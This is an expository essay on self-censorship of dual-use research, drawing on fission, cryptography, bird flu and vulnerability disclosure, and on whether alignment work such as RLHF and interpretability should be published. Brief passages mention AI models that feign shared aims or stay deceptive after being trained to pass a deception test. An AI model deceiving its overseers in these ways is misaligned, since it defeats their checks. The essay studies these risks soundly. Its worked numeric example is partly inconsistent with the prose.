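# Precedents for Self-Censorship of Dual-Use Research and Their Fit to AI Alignment

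## What self-censorship of dual-use research is

Dual-use research has a legitimate purpose, but someone could also use its results to cause serious harm. Self-censorship of such research means that the researchers, their employers or a journal choose to withhold a result when no law requires it. In the best-known case, American physicists stopped publishing on nuclear fission (the splitting of uranium atoms) in 1940 because they feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb. Cryptographers, virologists and computer security researchers have faced similar choices since.

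Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) now also have to decide whether to publish dual-use work. A method that makes AI systems safer might also make them more powerful, and more powerful systems bring their own dangers. The field has only a short record of such decisions, so people have looked to older fields. In *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, for example, Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues searched biology, computer security and nuclear technology for practices that AI companies could adopt. These fields offer both successes and failures, and it is not obvious which of them resemble AI.

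### What counts as dual-use

Nearly every discovery has some harmful use, so a workable definition of dual-use research needs a threshold. The World Health Organization's *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences* (2022) defines dual-use research broadly, as research with peaceful and beneficial aims that could yield knowledge, methods or products that someone could deliberately misuse to endanger the health of people, animals, plants or the environment. It defines a narrower class, dual-use research of concern, as research whose results someone could misapply with minor changes or none. The 2012 US policy set a similar threshold. It covered life-science research that one could reasonably expect to yield knowledge or products that someone could misapply directly, according to the *Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework* from ASPR, the emergency-preparedness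 office of the US health department.

A study of how influenza viruses attach to cells meets the broad definition, and a tested procedure for making such a virus spread more easily also meets the narrow one. WHO wrote both definitions for the life sciences but says the principles apply to other sciences too.

### How self-censorship differs from other kinds of secrecy

In self-censorship of dual-use research, a person who could lawfully publish a result decides not to. Under government classification, by contrast, the state decides what stays secret and can punish anyone who discloses it. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard tried both. In 1936 he got the British Admiralty to keep his patent on the nuclear chain reaction secret, as AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* (2016) recounts, and the state controlled the secret from then on. He also pressed for the American halt to fission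 publications in 1940, which physicists ran with no government participation, according to Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976).

Funding rules fall between voluntary restraint and law. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaced earlier federal policies on dual-use biology and barred federal money for experiments that make a biological agent more dangerous. Institutions that take federal life-science money must also avoid releasing information that would compromise national security or the security of the research. A laboratory can turn the money down, but one that depends on grants has little freedom to do so. The policy's guidance to journals is only a suggestion that editors "could consider" giving manuscripts on such research a stricter review than usual.

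A journal that declines to print a method is censoring itself. According to WHO's *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026), editors' checks on dual-use research are voluntary and inconsistent, and no international standard exists for weighing its risks and benefits. WHO's *Governance of dual-use research* lists alternative publication routes among the topics publishers discussed with WHO in September 2025. These routes weaken the checks because authors turned away by one outlet can go to another.

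Trade secrecy is meant to protect a firm's market position, whereas self-censorship is meant to prevent harm. A firm loses when any competitor learns its secret, but a self-censor may be glad to share a result with a competitor who will not misuse it. The two motives often occur together. An AI company that keeps a training method private may be protecting the public, its revenue or both, and outsiders cannot tell which from the silence alone.

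Scientists also have a much older habit of holding results back to protect their priority, the credit for being first. They wait until the work is ready, to keep distorted versions from spreading and rivals from using a hint to overtake them. According to Weart, Szilard learned in early 1939 of a telegram about the French physicist Frédéric Joliot with the words "Joliot's experiments secret", and took the secrecy for this kind of caution. Under the plan that Szilard and his colleagues put to the French that spring, physicists would instead share their manuscripts with cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark, including rivals, and keep them from the dictatorships. They would still submit papers to journals to establish priority, but the journals would delay printing.

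### The forms restraint can take

Researchers who decide on restraint still have to decide how much. Wasil and colleagues point out that publication is not an all-or-nothing matter, since a laboratory can choose what to release, to whom and when. The main forms are these:

- Total silence. The discoverer publishes nothing and gives no sign that there is anything to publish. IBM's cipher designers knew a powerful code-breaking method as early as 1974 and published no reference to it, as one of them disclosed two decades later (Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*).
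- Embargo. The parties agree to withhold a result until a set date or event. Glenn Seaborg's team sent two letters on the discovery of plutonium to the *Physical Review*, and the details stayed out of print until after the Second World War, as Inference (2021), a review magazine, recounts.
- Redaction. The authors publish the finding and remove the details that others would need to reproduce it. In 2011 a US advisory board asked two influenza teams to do this.
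- Restricted sharing. The discoverer gives the full result only to chosen people who need it for protective or scientific work. The American physicists of 1940 passed sensitive fission papers to a limited number of colleagues.
- Staged release. A developer puts out increasingly powerful versions of a system over time and watches what happens. OpenAI did this with its language model GPT-2 in 2019, beginning with the smallest version.
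- Warning those who can fix the problem first. In computer security this practice has the name coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw in a web browser, say, reports it privately to the company that makes the browser, and publishes after a fix or a deadline.

Several of these can operate at once. Szilard's 1939 plan, for example, combined delayed printing with restricted sharing. With all of them, a laboratory can end its silence at any time, but it cannot take a result back once others have read it. Wasil and colleagues argue that people deciding under deep uncertainty should take this asymmetry into account.

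However, the option to wait lasts only as long as the result stays secret. A leak can end that secrecy, and so can rediscovery, when someone else independently finds the result. The lead time is the time that withholding gains before others find or obtain the result. IBM's lead time was about sixteen years.

### Alignment research, capability and side effects

Developers train a modern AI system, such as the language model behind a chatbot, rather than writing out its behaviour rule by rule. Training adjusts a very large number of internal values until the system's output scores well on examples and feedback. The resulting system can be highly skilled and still pursue something its makers did not intend, or get round limits they meant it to respect. Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the aims and respect the limits that people intend. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks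 and Mazeika, 2022) uses "alignment" more narrowly, for one branch of safety research alongside robustness (withstanding attacks and unusual situations), monitoring (spotting hazards) and work on risks in the wider system around AI. The publication problem can arise in any of these branches.

Capability is what an AI system can do, whatever people use it for. It includes how accurately the system answers, how well it reasons and how long a series of decisions it can complete. A capability side effect is an increase in AI capability, or in how fast capability grows, caused by alignment research.

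Hendrycks and Mazeika call such increases "capabilities externalities" and explain them with three imaginary models. Model A is the starting point. Model B scores higher than A on some measure of safety and about the same on general capability. Model C scores higher than A on both, and its gain in general capability is a side effect of the safety work. Because a more capable system can avoid more mistakes but can also do more damage, researchers cannot tell from the safety score alone whether C leaves people safer. Hendrycks and Mazeika therefore ask researchers to measure and report both quantities.

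Some researchers have considered the possible side effects of their own proposals. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda, includes a short discussion of possible side effects for each research direction. *Representation Engineering* (2023), a paper on reading and steering the internal workings of language models, has an appendix that answers set questions about how the work bears on general capabilities. In one answer, the paper raises the possibility that developers or countries may race harder if people worry less about AI systems that only pretend to share their makers' aims. Self-assessment is a weak check, but it puts the possible harm on record.

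Alignment research that advances AI capabilities as a side effect fits the term "dual-use" imperfectly. The WHO's definition centers on intentional misuse, but a side effect can do damage without anyone intending harm. A well-meaning company may adopt an alignment method because it improves a product. The danger, if there is one, is that AI systems everywhere become more capable before anyone has learned to control them. Greater capability also brings large benefits. Someone who calls a piece of alignment research dual-use is therefore claiming both that it advances capability and that the advance does serious harm, and an opponent can dispute either claim.

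### Information hazards

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this kind of danger the general name "information hazard." *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines it as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Bostrom leaves aside false information, which can also hurt people. The term has since entered regulation, with the US Government including information hazards among the consequences that can bring a biological experiment under its 2026 policy.

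Bostrom classifies these hazards partly by how the information spreads. A data hazard lies in specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. An idea hazard lies in a general idea that a capable reader can develop alone. For example, the idea of making a bomb from fission may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs, and sometimes just showing that something is possible makes others more likely to succeed. The type of hazard matters when choosing a form of restraint, because redaction removes data but leaves the idea in print. If a reader could grasp an alignment method from a two-sentence description and try it out the same week, removing the code from the paper would offer very little protection.

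An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to a dangerous idea, even if the idea is already public. Clumsy attempts to conceal an idea often create this hazard, because an adversary who notices them may infer that the idea is valuable and study it harder.

Bostrom also classifies hazards by their effect. An enemy hazard is the risk that an adversary grows stronger by learning something, as the fission physicists feared Germany would. A competitiveness hazard requires only a rival, who need not wish to do harm. One type is the loss of a firm's intellectual property. A development hazard is the risk that progress in a field gives people new abilities that lead to harm, through accidents or through misuse by many different people. It does not depend on any particular enemy or rival. Bostrom admits that the boundary between development hazards and the adversarial kinds is somewhat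 vague, and that one technology can pose both.

Restricted sharing is harder for alignment research because its capability side effects are largely a development hazard. Szilard and his colleagues could propose sending fission results to friendly laboratories because they feared the unfriendly ones. But an AI company that receives an alignment result in confidence could also use it to build a more capable system.

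Safety research can also intensify competition. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) covers tests for dangerous abilities in AI models. The results often track a model's overall capability, so competitors who see them could learn that they are falling behind and sacrifice safety to catch up. The paper advises developers to tell each other promptly about unexpected or important alignment failures, but by default to describe the model's training only in outline.

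These terms don't settle whether to withhold information. Bostrom thinks that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to proceed as though it did not exist, because the benefits of knowledge may far outweigh its harms. Policies that restrict information have also often served special interests. Where some response is needed, secrecy is only one option, and researchers and funders can also put less effort into discovering the dangerous information.

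### The four main precedents

In the spring of 1939, Szilard and a few colleagues tried to persuade laboratories outside the dictatorships to withhold their results on nuclear chain reactions. The attempt failed when Joliot's team in Paris chose to publish. A new scheme in 1940 stopped publication of such results within the United States.

The Data Encryption Standard became the US national cipher standard in 1977. Its designers at IBM had built in protection against differential cryptanalysis, which breaks ciphers by tracking how the difference between two messages changes as the cipher scrambles them. After discussions with the National Security Agency, the US code-breaking service, IBM kept the method secret. Outside researchers published it around 1990.

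In 2011 two research teams produced forms of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, and a US advisory board asked them to publish without their methods. The board changed its advice the next year, and both papers appeared in full.

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure is an ongoing practice in computer security rather than a single episode. Researchers warn the software maker about a flaw before the public, then publish once a fix exists or the deadline passes, so the withholding is temporary.

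The outcome of any one of these cases does not show whether withholding would work for alignment research. Anyone who draws the analogy has to check whether each circumstance that made restraint succeed or fail also holds for alignment. In 1939, for instance, nearly all important American physics papers passed through the office of one journal editor. Someone who cites the fission case in favour of secrecy about AI has to show that AI research has a comparable point of control, or that secrecy could work without one.

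## The argument for withholding, and the conditions it needs

A published result reaches everyone who can read it, including people who will do harm with it, on purpose or through carelessness. If the discoverer stays silent, those people must find the result themselves or do without it, and everyone else gains time to prepare. Whether silence actually reduces harm depends on the result and on the field. The argument needs six conditions:

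1. Publication would help those who cause harm more than those who prevent it. Otherwise silence leaves people less safe.
2. Everyone else able to publish the result also stays silent. A single publication ends the secrecy.
3. Rediscovery is slow. If another laboratory is a week away from the same result, the lead time is a week.
4. The result still reaches those who need it for protective or scientific work.
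5. Someone uses the time gained, for instance to build a defence. Otherwise much of the harm simply arrives later.
6. Those who keep silent can judge which results to withhold. They can also bear the cost, which may include lost credit, funding and feedback.

Careful people can still make mistakes when they withhold research. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) describes a team that reported a new type of botulinum toxin, a nerve poison, in 2013. The team found that existing antitoxins did not neutralise it and asked to publish without its genetic sequence. The journal agreed because no antitoxin was known to work. But without the sequence, few other groups could try to develop one. When other laboratories obtained strains of the bacterium, their tests contradicted the team's claims about both the sequence and the antitoxins. Withholding the sequence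 had put the fourth condition at risk and made the sixth harder to meet, since outsiders could not check how dangerous the toxin was.

### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders

The most detailed treatment of the first condition for AI is Shevlane and Dafoe's *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020). They wrote it after the dispute over GPT-2's staged release, in which both OpenAI and its critics had borrowed their arguments from computer security. In international relations, "offense-defense balance" means the relative ease of attacking and defending. Shevlane and Dafoe apply the term to a piece of knowledge and ask whether disclosing it would help attackers or defenders more.

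They begin with what each side would know without publication. Attackers might discover the result independently or learn it from other attackers, and the more likely this is, the less harm publication adds. Defenders might also discover it on their own, in which case publication helps them less. Publication can give defenders an insight or alert them to a danger, but the alert is redundant if there is only one obvious way to misuse the technology. A defender like Facebook, which has many AI researchers of its own, may be the party most likely to have found the insight already.

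The next factor is whether attackers can use the result. A potential attacker has to notice the paper, understand it and have whatever else the attack requires, which may be almost nothing or a large investment. Attackers can also use defensive knowledge. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a system that writes fake news, partly to detect fake news. When the team used the detector to filter Grover's articles, the ones that got through were harder to detect. An attacker with a copy of the detector could do the same.

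The remaining questions are whether a defence exists and how quickly it can spread. Publication can prompt more people to look for a defence, but that does little good if there is none to find. The blueprint of a centrifuge for enriching uranium, for example, does not help anyone build a better bunker. Where a defence does exist, people still have to adopt it. Software makers can often write a patch within weeks and send it out by automatic update. Locks are slower to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace master-key systems, building by building, with locks that had no master key.

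Shevlane and Dafoe think that AI misuse often resembles the lock problem. In one of their cases, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited the habit of recognising people by voice, which is useful and which nobody can patch. Software that detects artificial voices might help, but a telephone company would have to monitor calls, pay for the computation and deal with false alarms. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication would worsen security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. They reason from examples and do not measure the balance of benefit and harm.

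Later writers have both strengthened the conclusion and questioned the evidence for it. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), a report on the risks of letting anyone download an AI model, attributes to Shevlane and Dafoe the view that open publication will probably favour attackers more as models become more capable and complex. The report keeps the word "tentative", but this view is a forecast, whereas Shevlane and Dafoe's 2020 paperNF refers only to a significant fraction of cases. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) then faulted the report's analysis of cyberattacks because it identified no clear attackers and gave no evidence that open models had contributed to any incident by helping people make malware. The criticism concerns one application of the framework, but anyone who uses the framework to argue that publication helps attackers has to specify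 which attackers it helps and how much it adds to what they can already do.

By 2026 the evidence was still thin. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists many open questions about how to shift the balance from attack towards defence. According to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out scientific work, no public benchmark measures this balance for systems that run the whole research process on their own. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that some early polling of experts suggests attackers may have the advantage in cybersecurity, at least for now.

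The benefit to defenders also depends on someone doing the defensive work. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) reviewed surveys of work on attacking and protecting AI systems. Papers on attacks are often more numerous and bring more public reward, while papers on defences often have to meet a higher standard to count as strong contributions. A good defensive idea may also stall because nobody engineers, deploys or maintains it. This weakens the usual case for publishing, which assumes that a known weakness will attract people to fix it. It also weakens the case for withholding, because the time gained is of little use if few people are working on defences.

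### The Goldilocks zone

Publication most helps people who are skilled enough to use a result but not to discover it, a range of ability that Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". Less capable people cannot use the result, and more capable people would find it on their own.

The width of the zone depends on the knowledge. If only a handful of the world's best scientists could have had an insight, the zone extends upwards to include almost everyone able to apply it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this the "Einstein case". If the result is a ready-made program for breaking into computers, the zone extends downwards to attackers with very little skill. A single AI paper can contain several kinds of knowledge, each with its own zone:

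- The scientific insight matters most to highly capable groups that just failed to reach it.
- The code matters most to less capable groups, since a strong group could rewrite it from the paper.
- The trained model matters most to people who cannot afford to train their own.

A laboratory that releases only some of these is therefore choosing whom to help. Withholding the code and the trained model does little to slow the largest AI companies, which can reproduce both.

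Lewis and colleagues make a similar distinction for biology. If the likely wrongdoers are few and sophisticated, they probably already have the information that is easy to discover, so researchers can share it widely. Publishing even an easy discovery can be risky if the wrongdoers are many and unskilled, because many of them could not have made it alone. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* proposes that developers profile potential adversaries, including their prior knowledge, before releasing a model for download.

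For the third condition, this means that the speed of rediscovery depends on who is looking. A leading company might find in a month what would take a small group years, and the relevant lead time is the one over whoever would do the harm.

### Choosing a rule for the whole field

Attackers could also get a result because another scientist publishes it. Researchers who want to publish often argue that their own silence achieves nothing if someone else will publish the result soon. Shevlane and Dafoe include this possibility in their list but say that it should not count, and that researchers should instead ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

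Suppose ten groups hold the same dangerous result. Each expects one of the others to publish, so each decides it may as well go first. All ten publish, even if they would all have preferred that nobody did. Each group's prediction is correct only because the others reason the same way.

One objection is that a lone researcher does not set the rule for the field. If the other nine groups are going to publish next month anyway, the tenth group's silence delays the result by only a month, and the group loses the credit. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the general problem in 1975. According to *Making No Difference* (2021), a Pomona College course summary of his paper, Glover held that an act that truly makes no difference to the outcome is not wrong. He was unconvinced by the question "what if everyone did it?", largely because it is unclear how to describe "it". Everyone might do well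 to avoid publishing dangerous results, but it is much less clear that everyone should avoid publishing dangerous results that nine other groups are about to print.

The best reply draws on *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016). When many well-meaning people can each publish a result, it will come out if just one of them overrates the benefits. Bostrom and colleagues suggest several norms to counter this, one of which a researcher can follow without agreement or contact with the others: publish only if you judge that most of those able to publish would vote for it. They add that a rule consequentialist, who thinks that right acts are those permitted by the rules that would have the best results if generally accepted, could treat such a norm as binding. On that view, a researcher can have a duty to follow a good rule even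 without the power to make others follow it.

This reply works well for a researcher whose peers are mostly holding back, but much less well for one whose peers favour publication, since the same norm then allows publishing. Bostrom and colleagues also admit that history does not clearly support conformity, because much progress came from people who defied their contemporaries. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* bases its reply to them on that record. Glover's paper gives the lone researcher another reason for restraint. A seemingly trivial act can start a spiral, as when a party that loses a few votes looks hopeless and then loses more. A first publication might likewise persuade other groups that silence has failed.

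Shevlane and Dafoe's question therefore suits journals, funders and large companies, whose decisions cover many papers. A lone researcher should ask it too, but must also consider what others will do, because their behaviour determines the lead time. Even a short lead time does not always favour publishing. One commenter on *I Would Have Solved Alignment*, an essay that criticises secrecy among alignment researchers, argues that "someone else will publish it" can be a reason to wait. If people are bound to discover an idea on the way to building very capable AI, its first discoverer can keep developing it privately and discuss it freely once it is out. This is good advice only if the field loses little by waiting.

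### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a researcher finds an alignment method that would also speed up capability growth. In this invented example, the lead time, meaning how long others would need to find the method, is ten months. Each month of silence avoids 3 units of harm from faster capability growth but causes 2 units, because other alignment researchers must work without the method and AI systems are less safe as a result. Withholding therefore prevents a net 10 × (3 − 2) = 10 units of harm, so the researcher should withhold.

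In this version, the length of the lead cannot reverse the decision. Withholding would gain 5 units with a five-month lead and 20 with a twenty-month lead. But if the alignment progress lost rises from 2 units a month to 4, withholding does 10 units of net harm and the researcher should publish.

Lead time can determine whether withholding is worthwhile once withholding has a one-off downside, such as a security review or the loss of credit for the discovery. If that downside is 6 units, the net gain is the lead time multiplied by the difference between the two monthly figures, minus 6.

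| Situation | Lead time (months) | Harm avoided per month | Alignment progress lost per month | Net gain from silence | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 3 | 2 | +4 | Withhold |
| Rediscovery comes sooner | 5 | 3 | 2 | −1 | Publish |
| Few people use the time gained | 10 | 2 | 2 | −6 | Publish |
| More alignment researchers need the method | 10 | 3 | 3 | −6 | Publish |
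| Restricted sharing reaches many of them | 10 | 3 | 1 | +14 | Withhold |

From the starting point, withholding would stop being worthwhile if the lead time fell by 40%, to six months, if the alignment progress lost rose by 20%, to 2.4 units a month, or if the harm avoided fell by about 13%, to 2.6 units. With these numbers, the decision is most sensitive to errors in the harm avoided, which is also the hardest quantity to estimate.

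All six conditions enter this calculation. The second and third determine the lead time, and the first and fifth determine how much harm each month of withholding prevents. The fourth determines how much alignment progress the field loses. The sixth covers the one-off loss and the researcher's ability to estimate everything else.

*The Security Mindset, S-Risk and Publishing Prosaic Alignment Research* reports an estimate of this kind by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, for the whole field rather than a single paper. Christiano guessed that safety researchers make up 1% to 10% of all AI researchers, and that if they ignore side effects, they speed up capability by perhaps 10% as much as they would by working on it directly. He also guessed that a month of faster capability growth does perhaps ten times as much harm as a month of faster safety research does good. Multiplying these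 guesses gives a harm from side effects of between 1% and 10% of the benefit. The result favours openness, but Christiano expected the last of these three figures to rise as the world began to adapt to AI. The essay adapts the model to single publications and notes that reliable numbers are close to impossible to obtain.

### Accidents, and the other benefits of openness

Shevlane and Dafoe weigh only how publication affects security. They leave out its contribution to economic growth, quality of life and scientific progress, and how openness helps outsiders monitor research and keep it under civilian control. They therefore treat their framework as one input to a decision, and accept that these benefits may justify publishing research that makes misuse worse.

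In alignment research, some of the omitted benefits also affect safety. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, which discusses work on how an AI system's internal parts produce its behaviour, argues that alignment probably requires many people building on each other's results. Publication also brings newcomers into the field, helps them get jobs and grants, and exposes weak findings to criticism. An estimate of the alignment progress lost by withholding research would have to include all these effects, most of which take years to appear.

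The main framework deals with deliberate misuse, but in an appendix Shevlane and Dafoe extend it to accidents, where people use a technology negligently or put other goals ahead of its risks. The researcher still asks whether these people would get the knowledge anyway and whether they could apply it, and publication may still alert others to the danger. The main difference is that an accident involves a fault in the technology itself, which researchers can try to correct before or after they publish. If a text generator tends to produce profanity, its makers can delay publication until they have solved the problem. A misused technology is doing what its user wants, so defenders usually have to change its surroundings instead.

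Capability side effects resemble accidents more than misuse, but two things make the alignment case harder than the profanity case. First, the same developer might use a result to make its system both more capable and safer, in which case the first condition depends on how that one company would use it. Second, nobody has a general method for making highly capable systems safe, so a researcher who waits for the fault to disappear may wait indefinitely. Shevlane and Dafoe's AI examples, such as voice fraud and fake news, also involve far smaller harms than the disasters that many alignment researchers fear. The framework can accommodate larger harms, but these also make a useful defence more valuable.

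### Judging which results to withhold

The dangers of a result are often hard to see in the paper that reports it. Shevlane and Dafoe advise researchers to assess the family of methods that a paper may lead to, because later work can remove the weaknesses that make a method look harmless. Some people thought GPT-2 unsuitable for automated disinformation because its text was hard to direct, but later models soon began to overcome that problem. The advice is sensible, but following it requires researchers to forecast how their field will develop, which beginners are poorly placed to do. *The Security Mindset, S-Risk and Publishing Prosaic Alignment Research* urged caution, but its writer later withdrew strong support for that position, having been too new to the field to tell which results were hazardous.

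Experienced researchers disagree as well. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* recommends showing work with high potential to advance capabilities to a few trusted people first, and publishing the rest widely. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, replies there that some direct effects are worth checking for, but that trying to trace indirect effects is too difficult and leaves people paralysed. He also thinks that research too harmful to publish was mostly not worth doing. Nate Soares, another alignment researcher, would like a large community that shares results internally, keeps them from outsiders and promises not to use them to advance capabilities. But Soares says he would do this with "magic coordination powers", so his proposal assumes that the second condition is met.

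A formal procedure could take some of the burden off individuals. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes four levels of disclosure: full publication, publication with redactions, access for vetted outsiders, and delayed release. Each restriction would need approval from a committee that includes the lead researcher, a safety reviewer unconnected with the study and usually an outside expert. The committee would have to describe the threat, estimate the harm, consider milder measures, choose a level and set a date or condition for reconsidering. Its members would sign a public log that records the restriction without revealing the content, and anyone could appeal to a new committee.

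The review date would keep temporary withholding from becoming permanent through neglect, and access for vetted outsiders addresses the fourth condition. Outside checking is already scarce in alignment research. In a pilot sample of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent test of its central claim, so a committee may often have to judge the danger of a result that nobody else has confirmed. The form covers who could misuse the result, how and at what scale, so the committee would need a separate question to identify a result that advances capabilities as a side effect.

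## How alignment research can advance capabilities

The first condition for withholding is that publication would help those who cause harm more than those who prevent it. To test it on alignment research, one has to know how safety work turns into capability. There are three main routes:

- Direct reuse. Developers take an alignment technique and build a more capable product with it.
- Insight. A finding about how models work suggests a better design or a quicker way to train one.
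- Reliability. Customers pay more for a system that does what they ask, and the prospect of revenue draws investment into larger systems.

One piece of work can advance capabilities by all three routes, but withholding it does not block them equally. A laboratory that keeps a paper private can slow other people's reuse of the technique and deny them the insight. It can still sell a more reliable product, though, and rivals who see the product succeed will invest too.

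### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in text from the internet. A model with only this training may continue a question with more questions, because web pages often do. RLHF then trains the model further, towards answers that people prefer.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied it to OpenAI's model GPT-3 with the help of about 40 contractors. The work had three steps:

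1. Contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them.
2. Contractors ranked several answers to the same request. From these rankings the team trained a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a person would prefer.
3. The language model produced new answers, the reward model scored them, and a learning algorithm adjusted the language model to raise its score.

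The reward model stands in for the contractors, who could not have rated every answer by hand. OpenAI called the resulting models InstructGPT.

Alignment researchers developed the method for alignment work. Paul Christiano first wrote about the idea in 2015 and worked on it at OpenAI from 2017, when most researchers he spoke to thought that training AI on expensive human judgments was impractical. Early versions trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents. Christiano saw the method as groundwork for more ambitious schemes in which AI systems would help people judge work too hard for them to assess alone. InstructGPT was also a project of OpenAI's alignment team.

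The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the internal values that training adjusts) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3 received a few worked examples with each request. The final stage of training for the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days (a unit of total computation), compared with 3,640 for GPT-3. With less than 2% of GPT-3's training computation, OpenAI achieved what Ouyang and colleagues describe as a bigger gain in helpfulness than a hundredfold increase in model size would bring.

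These figures measure how much people liked the answers, which is only part of capability. On some public tests of reading comprehension and translation, human-feedback training initially made the model worse than GPT-3, and the team had to mix in more of the original training to recover most of the loss. Training made the small model's existing abilities much easier to use, but did not give it all the abilities of the large one. A paying customer may care more about ease of use than about the missing abilities.

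InstructGPT's safety and commercial gains were partly the same. When customers' requests had to be answered using only a supplied text, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. That reduction matters both to people who worry about AI deceiving its users and to companies selling tools that summarise documents. Ouyang and colleagues also acknowledge that a model that follows its users' intentions better is easier to misuse.

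Alignment researchers use the term "alignment tax" for the performance a model loses when developers align it, and warn that developers may not adopt a method with a high tax. Researchers therefore have a safety reason to look for methods that companies will want for reasons other than safety. The more they succeed, the more likely their work is to advance capabilities too.

### Christiano's defence of RLHF and the replies

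OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot trained with human feedback, in November 2022. The bank UBS estimated that it had about 100 million monthly users by January 2023. Some alignment researchers concluded that their field had helped start an AI race. Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, replied that the work had still been worth doing.

He mainly argued that researchers cannot study harder alignment problems productively until someone has implemented the basic solution. Several more ambitious proposals need the same technical parts. He thought the work advanced capabilities only slightly, because safety researchers are few and do not aim to speed things up. In his view, training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and other developers would have adopted human feedback once it mattered commercially. He also warned that if researchers avoided the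 method, people would underestimate AI for longer and then catch up abruptly. He made a "wild" guess that his own work at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020 had sped up AI progress in that period by a few tenths of a percent and had brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days.

A commenter replying to *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* thought human feedback was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. The commenter estimated that ChatGPT had led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, partly by setting off competition between Google and Microsoft. Christiano answered that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was free, easy to use and built for conversation, and because the public had not noticed how good the underlying models had become.

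The two disagreed less about how much investment ChatGPT had attracted than about how much that investment would speed up AI. The commenter estimated total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, and Christiano was willing to accept that ChatGPT had added 2% to 5% to a total that large. He guessed that, without the release, human-level AI would have arrived one to four weeks later. The commenter estimated eight to sixteen weeks, reasoning that much of the new money would go directly into building such AI.

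Neither Christiano nor his critic had good evidence on how much of ChatGPT's success came from human feedback. OpenAI had two similar models, one trained to imitate highly rated answers and the other trained against a reward model, and Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested a real but modest difference between them. Other commenters pointed out that the models might also have differed in their original training data. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot behaved badly in early 2023, the critic took this as evidence that companies could not sell a chatbot without human feedback. That argument relied on a guess about how Microsoft had trained the chatbot, and one commenter replied that Microsoft had just done the simpler kind of training poorly.

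Another commenter argued that Christiano's work on RLHF had made no difference if other people would have developed it anyway, and had done harm by advancing capabilities if they would not have. Christiano replied that doing something sooner matters even if it is bound to happen, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. This answers the objection, but it also limits what he can prove by pointing to other developers, because if they would soon have developed RLHF themselves, his work did less good as well as less harm.

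By 2026, withholding RLHF had long ceased to be an option. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes safety fine-tuning as a core component of modern language models, done with reinforcement learning, examples of good answers, or both. The survey also cites research arguing that such training often suppresses dangerous behaviour without removing the underlying ability, so later training on an unrelated task can bring the behaviour back. This makes the method's safety benefit look shallower than its commercial benefit. It is still compatible with Christiano's position, since he defended RLHF as a first step and expected simple versions to run into difficulties.

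### Publishing interpretability research

Interpretability is the study of a model's inner workings. Alignment researchers hope to use it to find out, for example, whether a model whose answers look honest is concealing something. The same knowledge could also advance capabilities. *The risk reward tradeoff of interpretability research* observes that models people do not understand are harder to use and improve, as well as riskier to rely on.

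In 2023, Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan asked whether researchers should publish interpretability work. They knew of no attempt to make a model more interpretable that had also made it more capable, but they knew of two papers on more capable designs whose core motivation included an interpretability finding. They also expected good interpretability tools to speed up ordinary development, since an engineer who can check whether a model has learned a concept can correct its training sooner.

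Hobbhahn and Chan did not find this short list reassuring. They thought interpretability would probably advance capabilities roughly in proportion to its usefulness for alignment, so the lack of side effects might only mean that the tools were still weak. They also worried that if researchers published a test for deception, developers could train models to pass it, and the models might then remain deceptive in ways the test did not cover.

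Their advice varied with the kind of result. A foundational insight carries the most risk because it could change how everyone designs or trains models. Methods for detecting a property inside a model carry less risk, and another example of a known mechanism carries very little. They also ranked audiences, starting with a few trusted colleagues who share a document, then an online forum for alignment researchers, a public preprint, and a major conference. They thought that most of the direct benefit to alignment comes from a small community working on similar problems, and that most of the people a conference reaches care more about capability.

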